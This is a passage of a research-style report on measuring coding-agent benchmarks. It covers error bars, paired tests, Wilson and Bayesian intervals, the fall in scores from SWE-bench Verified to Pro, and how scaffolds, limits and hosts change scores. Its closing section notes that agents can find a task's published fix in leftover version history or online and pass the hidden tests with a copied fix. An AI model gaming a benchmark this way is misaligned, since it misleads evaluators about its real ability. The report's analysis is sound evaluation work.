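More attempts reduce the error in a paired comparison more than in a single score. Pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks, and Wang finds that most of the remaining variation usually comes from differences between attempts. In one of Wang's examples, two versions of a model in training differed on Verified by 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved states of the model) raised the difference to 3.5 standard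 errors.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*²

*V* is the variance of the per-task differences, *δ* is the true gap, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% threshold. Using illustrative values, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 tasks. For agents that disagree as often as A and B, detecting the same gap would take about 1,130 tasks, more than twice as many as Verified has.

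A paired test needs the results for each task, but developers often publish only totals. Wang suggests then using one agent's standard error as a rough guide to the standard error of the difference. For A and B, this gives 2.0 points, somewhat above the true 1.6.

Checking whether two agents' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference between their scores. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap, but this is a much stricter test than it seems. When agents score around 70% on 500 tasks, their intervals separate only if the lead is about 8 points. The unpaired test requires a lead of 5.6 points, and the paired test, with this much disagreement between the agents, requires about 3.1.

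### When the benchmark is small

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialized benchmarks have too few tasks for this to work. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true solve rates and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer tasks. Clustered and paired intervals also failed on small samples.

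The problem is most obvious near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives quite different results there. For 50 tasks:

| Solved | Bell-curve interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 57.3% to 82.7% | 56.2% to 80.9% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

An agent can't solve 101.9% of tasks, and 50 successes out of 50 do not prove that it will never fail.

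Their other alternative, a Bayesian method, starts from a prior, which is how plausible each solve rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, in which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After *S* successes on *N* tasks, the updated plausibilities follow a standard curve, Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*), and the middle 95% of that curve is called a credible interval. For 50 out of 50, it runs from 93.0% to just under 100%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

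Critics of Bayesian methods usually object to the choice of prior. The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew its true solve rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the bell-curve ones.

They deliberately give no minimum number of tasks for the simple formula. For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, each end of the Wilson interval is within 0.2 points of the simple formula's, so Miller's method is fine. On a 50-task benchmark where agents score above 90%, the Wilson or Bayesian interval is clearly better and just as easy to calculate.

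### Hierarchical models

Agent results often have several layers. Attempts belong to tasks, tasks belong to repositories or subjects, and several models may attempt all the tasks. A hierarchical model estimates all the layers together. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a version that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed for evaluations. They accept Miller's case for error bars but argue that his methods need more data than agent tests can supply, since a single task may cost hundreds of dollars.

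In a simple hierarchical model, group *j* has its own solve rate *p*ⱼ, and the groups' rates come from a common distribution:

solved tasks in group *j* ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

log(*p*ⱼ/(1 − *p*ⱼ)) ~ Normal(*μ*, *τ*)

The logarithm keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. The model starts from priors that the analyst chooses and uses the data to estimate the typical level *μ* and the spread between groups *τ*. If the groups are similar, the model pulls each group's estimate closer to the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

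In a simplified calculation with Qiu's 3.4%, the estimate for a group of *n*ⱼ tasks gives a weight of about *n*ⱼ/(*n*ⱼ + 28) to the group's own result and the rest to the overall average. If an agent scores 70% overall and solves the one Flask task in Verified, its raw Flask score is 100%, but the pooled estimate is 71%. If it also solves all eight Requests tasks, its Requests estimate is about 77%. Django has 231 tasks, so its own score gets a weight of 89% and the estimate stays close to that score.

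Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions, where it scored 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, where it scored 84%. A plain average of all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects. Luettgau and colleagues say the plain average overestimates Claude's performance, but it measures something different, because it gives every question equal weight. Averaging the two subject scores directly would also give the subjects equal weight. The stronger argument for the hierarchical model is that it also carries the uncertainty from each layer into the overall estimate.

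UK AISI's summary page *HiBayES* describes a test of four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose agents. The models tended to solve a task nearly always or almost never. A statistical model that allowed success rates to vary this widely fitted the results better than one that did not.

The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. NIST used a related method on its 22 models and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages gave, but only when the statistical model described the data reasonably well. A few repositories provide little information about *τ*, so the prior can largely determine the interval's width.

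One of the HiBayES decision rules, which treats two models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other, is also doubtful (Luettgau and colleagues). With few tasks, the intervals can be very wide, and one may fall inside the other only because there isn't enough data to tell the models apart. A safer rule is to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and to call the models equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that amount of zero in either direction.

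### Errors that more data does not remove

These intervals account only for chance error. Suppose an agent can solve 70% of a certain kind of task, but the tests for 5% of the tasks reject every solution. Its expected score is 66.5%. With 500 tasks, the interval extends about 4 points each way and will usually still include 70%. With 5,000 tasks, it extends only 1.3 points each way and will almost always exclude 70%.

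Contamination shifts the score in the other direction. Neither clustering nor a Bayesian prior on the solve rate corrects for it unless the analyst adds outside information about which tasks are affected.

An interval also doesn't cover differences in test conditions. Anthropic reported that an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Even twice that margin would not cover the gap. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because organizations that run benchmarks often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

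## The fall in solve rates from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, 2025

Differences in test conditions also help explain the best-known drop in scores between two agent benchmarks. In September 2025, Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had solved over 70% of the tasks in Verified but solved only 23.3% and 22.7% of those in Pro, respectively. Deng and colleagues saw this as evidence of a critical gap between what agents could do and what professional software development requires.

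The Verified scores came from the models' developers, who chose their own scaffolds and settings. The AI product directory There's An AI For That lists them as 74.9% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Scale AI measured the Pro scores, running every model in SWE-agent with tight limits on turns and cost. GPT-5 scored 51.6 points lower on Pro, but nearly half of that difference disappears under more similar conditions.

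### Larger changes in less familiar code

Deng and colleagues thought many Verified tasks were too small to resemble professional work. In 161 of the 500 tasks, the reference fix changes only one or two lines. The team excluded tasks with fixes of up to about ten lines from Pro, where the average fix changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. A few very large fixes probably raise that average, since Deng and colleagues mention only "over 100 tasks" with more than 100 changed lines.

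Deng and colleagues built the tasks in SWE-bench Pro from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) in which the second commit fixed a bug or added a feature. Besides Python, Pro includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. They took at most 100 tasks from any repository, so no single repository can dominate the score as Django does in Verified. Engineers built the environments by hand and ran the tests three times to find unreliable ones. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

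The 1,865 tasks form three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Tasks and results public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Tasks and results private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Tasks private, results public |

Deng and colleagues say that each repository supplies 50 to 100 tasks, but this can't be true of the commercial set, which averages 15.

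The open-source projects use the GPL or similar licenses, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI developers from training on the code. But the code is still online, where web scrapers can collect it despite the license. The commercial set is better protected because the startups' code isn't public. Scale AI could use the held-out set to check whether developers have tuned their agents to the public tasks, since it resembles the public set but nobody outside the company can see it. Scale Labs does not plan to put results from the held-out set on its public leaderboards.

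Solve rates varied widely within Pro. In some repositories every model solved less than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than half. Some models solved more than 30% of tasks in Python and Go, but in JavaScript and TypeScript the rates ranged from almost zero to over 30%. Scores also fell as the reference fixes grew longer and touched more files, although the groups with the largest fixes contain only about 20 to 30 tasks each.

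This suggests that leaving out small edits lowered the scores. If GPT-5 solved all of the 161 smallest tasks in Verified, its overall 74.9% would mean about 63% on the other 339, so removing those 161 could lower its score by at most 12 points. Pro's ten-line rule would remove many more tasks. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, says on its 2026 page about SWE-bench Pro that the median fix in Verified changes four lines. If so, more than half of Verified would be too small for Pro, and removing those tasks could lower the score by more than 12 points.

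### Fifty turns or two hundred and fifty

Published accounts of the turn limit differ. The first version of the paper gives a maximum of 200 turns and mentions no cost limit. On 3 October 2025, Scale AI wrote in the benchmark's code repository that the runs for the paper had stopped at 50 turns or $2 per task. Scale AI added that this had limited the models' performance and that it was running further tests with 250 turns and no cost limit.

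The revised paper also gives 50 turns and $2 for its lower set of scores, and a footnote on the leaderboard mentions the same 50-turn limit, so the figure of 200 is almost certainly a mistake. But the revision introduced a new inconsistency, because its text still describes a 50-turn limit while its main table gives Claude Sonnet 4 the 42.7% that Scale AI's project page reports for 250 turns. Readers who rely on the text will think the higher scores came from the tighter limit.

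The limits on turns and spending changed together, so no published result separates their effects. A dollar limit also gives a cheap model more text to work with than an expensive one. The looser limits raised the score of GPT-5 at high effort by 15.9 points and that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 25.1. The GPT-5 gain is less certain because Scale AI's first run with these limits scored only 36.3%, a gain of 10.4 points. Scale AI later reported 41.8% under the same stated limits, or about 40 more solved tasks.

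Deng and colleagues' analysis of failed attempts gives some idea of why the limits mattered so much. They had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failure and choose one cause from a list. For three of the models, the results were:

| Model | Failures with no submission | Most common cause among these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | Errors in using tools (97.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | Too much text in context (61.6%) |
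| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26.0% | Errors in using tools (69.9%) |

More than half of the failed runs by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 ended before the agent submitted anything. An agent that spends 20 turns on failed commands or rereading files can recover if it has 250 turns, but with a limit of 50 it has only 30 left for a change across four files.

However, the list of causes had no entry for running out of turns or money. When a limit stopped an attempt, the grading model had to assign it another cause, so some "tool errors" may be the last thing that happened before the cutoff. The analysis also covers 920 failures by Claude Opus 4.1 on a set of 731 tasks, so the numbers don't correspond to one run of the benchmark.

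Scale Labs' leaderboard has no score for Claude Opus 4.1 under the looser limits. Its fall from 74.5% to 22.7%, which is half of the original comparison, therefore can't be corrected with later runs as GPT-5's can. Opus 4.1 may have had less to gain from the looser limits, given how often it submitted something, but this is a guess.

The scaffold could also have affected the result. Deng and colleagues tried Agentless, which had given GPT-4o its best score on Verified in 2024, but it had trouble with edits that spanned several files, so they used SWE-agent for the published scores. Both the scaffold and the tasks therefore changed between GPT-4o's 33.2% on Verified and its 4.9% on Pro.

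### Fuller instructions than Verified

Pro's tasks are larger than Verified's, but the agent also gets more help. In one project, the original commit message was "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no further description. (A vCard is a file that holds someone's contact details.) A human writer expanded it into a full issue with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behavior, including that the importer should ignore properties it doesn't recognize instead of stopping.

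The requirements and function names agents also receive are just as detailed. One task, from the Internet Archive's book catalog Open Library, asks for Google Books as a backup source of information. The interface section of its instructions names the functions `fetch_google_book` and `stage_from_google_books`, the file they belong in, and what each should accept and return. The requirements also follow the tests closely, giving the exact wording of an error message if a test checks for it.

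Without these additions, GPT-5 at high effort solved about 61 of the 731 public tasks instead of 189, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 60 instead of 166. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false negatives. In the Open Library task, for example, an agent might correctly add Google Books with a function called `get_google_metadata`, but a test that calls `fetch_google_book` would fail because the agent had no way to know that name. Reviewers for Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index*, a selection of difficult tasks from many benchmarks, found a similar problem even with the full instructions. They rejected Pro material because the tests checked log formats and labels inside web pages that the instructions never mentioned.

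The result may also reflect a real weakness in the agents. Developers often receive vague requests and have to work out the details from the surrounding code or similar features, or by asking someone. An agent that fails to consider how to handle a malformed record has done the job badly, regardless of how it names its functions. Deng and colleagues partly accept this. They say agents should be able to solve the tasks from the problem statement alone, and they list overly prescriptive instructions among the benchmark's limitations.

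The two explanations apply to different parts of the missing information. Hiding the name of a new function makes the test unfair because the name is an arbitrary choice. Much of the expected behavior can be inferred, so hiding that part makes the test harder but still reasonable. The experiment removed both at once. Removing only the requirements and keeping the interface would have helped separate the two explanations, as would asking developers to review the rejected patches.

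GPT-5 lost 128 tasks overall. The share of tasks it could do from the problem statement alone is between 8.4%, if none of those losses were false negatives, and about 26%, if all of them were. Wrong names probably explain many of the losses, because a single one is enough to fail a task. But a test that depends on the names can't measure how well an agent works out requirements, so 8.4% is a poor estimate of that ability either way.

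SWE-bench Pro's tasks are harder than Verified's, but they come with extra instructions that make them easier to solve. Agents on Verified get only the original issue text. Without Pro's extra instructions, solve rates would have fallen even further in 2025.

### Scores on the startups' code

The best score on the commercial set in the original paper was 17.8%, by Claude Opus 4.1. These results appeared alongside the first public scores, with one description of the settings for both, so the same limits of 50 turns and $2 almost certainly applied. The proper comparison is with Scale AI's earlier public leaderboard, which has the scores from the tighter limits. The margins below combine that leaderboard's margins with those Morph lists for the commercial set:

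| Model | Public | Commercial | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

All five models did worse on the commercial set, but only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by more than their margins of error. The true margins are probably somewhat wider because the tasks are clustered by repository.

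Comparing scores obtained under different limits can easily make the fall look much larger. Scale AI replaced the public scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with results from the looser limits but left their commercial scores unchanged. Morph shows the new public scores beside the old commercial ones, which makes Claude Sonnet 4 appear to drop from 42.7% to 9.1%. Three quarters of that 33.6-point difference comes from the change in limits.

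Newer models do far better on the startups' code. According to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads the commercial leaderboard with 51.5%, compared with 61.5% on the public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 47.1%, which is 4.8 points below its public score, and GPT-5.4 scores 43.4%, which is 15.7 points below. All three used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold on both sets. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on the public set but is slightly behind it on the commercial set, where the gap between them is well within the margin of error.

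Scale AI gives two explanations for the lower commercial scores. The paper points to the greater complexity of business software, and the leaderboard page emphasizes that models haven't seen the code before. Either could be right, but the results don't show which, because nobody has compared the commercial tasks with public ones of similar size and difficulty. The held-out set would be a better test of prior exposure, since its tasks come from the same kind of project as the public ones.

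### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

The rise OpenAI reported on the public set starts from GPT-5's score at medium effort, with limits of 50 turns and $2. It ends at 80.3%, which matches the score Anthropic published in June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to R&D World (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, but Fable 5 hands over to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when a safety filter is triggered.

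Anthropic's conditions were much more generous than Scale AI's first ones. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's technical report on the models, says that its coding scores generally came from maximum effort and an average of five trials. GPT-5's later results make it possible to divide the rise into steps:

| Model and conditions | Solve rate | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort, 50 turns, $2 | 23.3% | |
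| GPT-5, high effort, 50 turns, $2 | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort, 250 turns, no cost limit | 41.8% | 15.9 |
| Anthropic's June 2026 release, own conditions | 80.3% | 38.5 |

The first two steps, which involve no new model, account for 18.5 of the 57 points, or about a third of the rise. The share is a little under a quarter if you use GPT-5's first, lower result under the looser limits.

The result is similar when measured from Claude Sonnet 4, which was in the original paper and scored 42.7% once Scale AI loosened the limits. The rise from there to 80.3% is 37.6 points. That is still very fast progress for eight months, and it cuts the share of unsolved tasks from 57% to 20%.

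Some of the remaining rise may also come from Anthropic's scaffold and settings. Scale AI changed the tests too. A later note in its code repository says it removed a few in February 2026 that were out of date or that it had never meant to include. Some of these required the year to be 2025. Removing those did not inflate the rise, because they would not have failed correct work until 2026.

To separate a model from its developer's conditions, someone has to test it elsewhere. Scale Labs runs its own tests, and so does the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model works in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. The developers' scores below come from CAIS and Morph:

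| Model | Scale Labs | CAIS | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 59.1% | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | – | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.0% | – | 56.4% |

Morph estimates that developers' scores are 10 to 30 points above Scale's, but the difference is often smaller for the same model. Of the models compared here, only GPT-5.2 Codex falls within that range, with a difference of 15.4 points, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in Scale's test than in OpenAI's own. The uniform tests also rank the models differently, with GPT-5.4 leading Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points at Scale Labs but trailing it by 6.2 at CAIS.

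Scale AI's test conditions also vary somewhat. The top five entries on its leaderboard used mini-SWE-agent, while most of the others used the older SWE-agent, and some entries still have the 50-turn limit. Scale AI found the two scaffolds comparable for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a result from one model is weak evidence that the same is true of the others.

As of November 2026, the highest score on Scale's leaderboard was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1, and the highest score reported by a developer was 89.9%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Scale's leaderboard has no Claude model newer than Opus 4.6, so the 28-point gap mainly reflects different models and is weak evidence about the effect of scaffolds.

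### How much harder Pro is

Developers' own scores on both benchmarks give a fairer comparison than the one from 2025, because each developer has an interest in giving its model good conditions on both. The following scores for Anthropic's models come from Morph and CAIS:

| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 29.3 | 4.0 |
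| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% | 23.3 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 | 4.8 |

The gap in points halves from the first model to the last. Much of this is because scores on Verified are almost at 100% and can't rise much further, while scores on Pro still can. The smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Pro is relatively easier for newer models.

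Odds avoid this problem. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks has odds of 4, because it solves four tasks for each one it fails. Dividing an agent's odds on Verified by its odds on Pro shows how much harder Pro is for that agent, whether its scores are high or low. For these five models, the ratio is between 3.5 and 4.8, with no clear trend.

GPT-5 fits the same pattern when it is allowed 250 turns. Its scores of 74.9% on Verified and 41.8% on Pro give an odds ratio of 4.2. The September 2025 comparison, 74.9% and 23.3%, gives 9.8, so by this measure it made Pro look more than twice as hard relative to Verified as the later results do.

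A ratio of about 4 still reflects both the difficulty of the tasks and grading problems, including any answers the models had memorized from Verified, which OpenAI considers a serious problem, and any correct solutions that Pro's faulty tests rejected.

### Dividing up the drop

GPT-5's published results allow a rough breakdown of its 51.6-point drop, from 74.9% on Verified to 23.3% on Pro. OpenAI reported the 74.9%, while Vals AI measured 69.0%. The 5.9-point difference came from OpenAI's scaffold, settings and selection of tasks, or from chance. Higher effort and looser limits raise the Pro score to 41.8%, which leaves a gap of 27.2 points from Vals AI's Verified score.

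Harder tasks could explain all of that remainder. GPT-5 solved 26% of Verified's one-to-four-hour tasks, a lower rate than its 41.8% on Pro. A benchmark made entirely of such tasks would give a low score even if its tests were perfect and no model had memorized any answers. The 26% comes from only 42 tasks and has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it can't show exactly how Pro compares with the harder part of Verified. It also doesn't rule out a contribution from memorized answers or faulty tests, since no published experiment changes task difficulty, memorization or test quality alone.

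The sizes below are for GPT-5:

| Cause of the drop | Evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 50 turns and $2 on Pro | Measured | 15.9 points, or 10.4 using the first run with looser limits |
| Medium instead of high effort on Pro | Measured, but possibly chance | 2.6 points |
| OpenAI's scaffold, settings and task selection on Verified | Measured only as a group | 5.9 points |
| Larger and harder tasks, in more languages | Plausible, probably the main part of the remainder | Part of 27.2 points |
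| Memorized answers on Verified | Plausible | Part of the same 27.2 points |
| Faulty tests on Pro | Plausible | Part of the same 27.2 points |
| Other differences between the scaffolds | Plausible | Part of the same 27.2 points |
| Extra instructions on Pro | Measured, but includes false negatives | Made the drop 17.5 points smaller |

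## How the scaffold and the agent's access change the score, 2025 to 2026

Several studies from 2026 isolate the effect of the scaffold, which the comparison of Verified with Pro couldn't do. They keep the model and the tasks fixed, change only the scaffold, and report score differences ranging from almost nothing to 27 percentage points.

### How a scaffold can lose a task

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds that accept models from any developer. They also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. They compared attempts at the same task to see where the scaffolds made a difference.

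In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move the text in an image to the left. It started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit afterwards, so GIMP kept waiting for more input. The scaffold PI sets no default time limit on commands, so the command never returned and the attempt ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image. The scaffold openJiuwen stopped the same kind of command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. Kimi then worked out what had gone wrong, found that GIMP had already written the image, and passed the task in 11 minutes.

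PI has no time limit on commands, and on two of the three benchmarks, 34 attempts in PI ended with a command that never returned. The missing limit matters less for GPT-6 Astra, which set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI. It got its best scores on two benchmarks in PI.

Stopping rules also suit some models better than others. OpenHands ends an attempt after several identical failed actions. It ended 55 attempts this way, and 48 of them were by Kimi, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Almost none earned any credit. When a response reaches the maximum length, PI ends the attempt, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen did this in 100 attempts, and 48 of those earned credit.

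A scaffold's handling of context affects the score most when the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The plain version shows the model the whole conversation and stops when the window is full. The modified version shortens old command outputs once the window is half full, and prompts the model to try something else if it keeps repeating a failed command. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 tasks with the plain version and 72 with the modified one. With 262,144 tokens, the two versions scored about the same. Lewis tested the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from shortening the outputs.

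The way a scaffold submits its work can change the score even more. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) connected the scaffold OpenClaw to 350 programming tasks in two ways. The model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks when it had to write its patch out as text, because the grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches. It solved 71.2% when it edited the files directly and the benchmark's software collected the changes.

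### Why the measured gaps differ

The largest sample comes from *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed records of agent attempts that NVIDIA had released. On 7,102 shared tasks, a Qwen3.5 model solved 47.3% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in OpenHands, a gap of 14.1 points (95% interval 12.3 to 16.0).

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller gaps. They ran two models once each in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also found mostly small differences between Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold for the same model:

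| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 1 model, 2 scaffolds | 7,102 | 14.1 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 models, 7 scaffolds | 350 | 10.2 to 24.3 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 scaffolds | 50 | 2 to 8 points |
| Liu and Han | 4 models, 3 scaffolds | 445 (391 for one model) | 1.8 to 9.2 points |
| Li and colleagues | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 63 | 6.3 to 27.0 points |

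Some of the disagreement is due to chance. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for Vats and Golev's largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points, which includes the 14 points that Srinivasan and colleagues found. Testing more scaffolds also makes an unusually good or bad result more likely.

Budget size probably explains part of the gap between SWE-agent and OpenHands. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated that if every attempt had stopped at 75,000 tokens, counting each message once, SWE-agent would have solved 28.7% of its tasks and OpenHands 27.2%. These figures cover each scaffold's full set of tasks instead of the 7,102 they share, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that much of SWE-agent's lead came from long attempts.

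Much of the spread in Zheng and colleagues' results comes from one scaffold, GenericAgent, which scored lowest with all three models. Without it and a modified version of it, the gaps shrink from 10.2, 24.3 and 10.2 points to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6. GenericAgent was also the cheapest scaffold with every model. With Qwen 3.6-flash, it cost $39 for the whole benchmark, compared with $104 for the top scorer, Hermes Agent, so it may have done less work on each task.

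With the model Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, one of their larger gaps. They traced some of the gap to responses that reached the length limit, which OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 affected tasks twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain of only about 1.5 points on the full set of 445. Cut-off responses therefore seem to explain only part of the gap.

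OpenCode also did well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, leading mini-SWE-agent with the same model by 14 points on the 45 longest tasks in Verified, but by under 2 points on the other 445. For most pairings, changing the scaffold made no more difference than repeating the run. On the 45 long tasks, either one typically changed the result of 13% of tasks, while changing the model changed 26%.

Whether a scaffold has a fault that a particular model keeps running into is a better guide to its effect on the score than the model's strength. Without such a fault, and with enough time and tokens for the agent, the difference between scaffolds on ordinary repair tasks is usually below 5 points. Epoch AI considers the effect larger for weaker models, and Zheng and colleagues found the biggest gap for their weakest model. But the 27-point gap in Li and colleagues' study was for Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest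 models they tested.

### Token budgets

An agent's token use grows faster than the number of steps, because each call to the model sends the earlier conversation again. If the first call contains *P* tokens and each step adds *g* more, the total input over *n* steps is

total = *nP* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

Liu and Han measured *P* and *g* for the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Putting their figures into the formula for an attempt of 100 steps gives:

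| Scaffold | First call (*P*) | Added per step (*g*) | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17,134 | 937 | 6.4 million |
| OpenCode | 7,579 | 681 | 4.1 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1,382 | 648 | 3.3 million |

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples these token totals, unless the scaffold shortens the history. A cap on total tokens would therefore stop Claude Code after fewer steps than mini-SWE-agent. But scaffolds also affect how many steps a model takes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code averaged 104. Mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, even though it sent the shortest instructions.

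Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode on the 45 long tasks. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Vats and Golev report a far larger difference in token use. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Both figures include tokens spent on failed attempts. They note that the scaffolds count tokens differently, but they consider the 40-fold ratio robust.

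The Goose figure is hard to believe, though. At Goose's 48% solve rate, it works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn over an average of 18 turns. Even mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, sent almost twice that in its first call, before there was any history. Goose's counter probably leaves out repeated text that OpenCode's counter includes, in which case the true difference is much smaller than 40-fold.

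On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed the token budget, scaffold and environments it uses for SWE-bench Verified, then retested key models. It describes the improvement in scores as significant but gives no figure, and because it changed all three at once, the results don't show which change raised the scores. An agent may now use 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens of repeated text that the model's host has stored. After every turn, the scaffold shows the model how much of the budget is left. Epoch AI has seen agents reach these limits only in abnormal cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so the budget should rarely affect the score.

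### The model's host and settings

The same model can also score differently depending on which application programming interface (API) the scaffold uses to connect to it, and some developers and hosting companies offer more than one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports scores up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API than with the older Chat Completions format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. One likely reason is that the older format can drop the model's earlier reasoning between steps, so the model has to redo it.

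Scores for open models can also depend on which company hosts them. Some of the cut-off answers in Epoch AI's tests came from hosts that allowed shorter responses than they advertised. Other hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Amazon's Bedrock service didn't receive the reasoning setting for the model gpt-oss, so it performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The newer model GLM-4.6 had more of these problems than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to test models as soon as they come out.

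Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers in this experiment, but for its public leaderboard it normally resolves them before reporting a score. Li and colleagues, by contrast, counted 25 of Kimi's attempts in PI as failures on one benchmark after the connection to the model broke off. They treat this as a weakness of the scaffold, but a more reliable connection could have raised PI's score without any change to PI.

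Default sampling settings also differ. Three common evaluation programs that Epoch AI examined use temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, so evaluators who keep the defaults in different programs are running different tests. Epoch AI found no clear effect on GPQA-Diamond scores, but that benchmark tests single answers, so the result is weak evidence about agents, which make many choices in sequence. Liu and Han left these settings to the model's host in all three scaffolds, which kept them from differing by scaffold.

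### Looking up the published fix

An agent may find the published fix for a SWE-bench or SWE-bench Pro task in leftover version history or, if it has internet access, online. A copied fix can pass the hidden tests just as an original one can.

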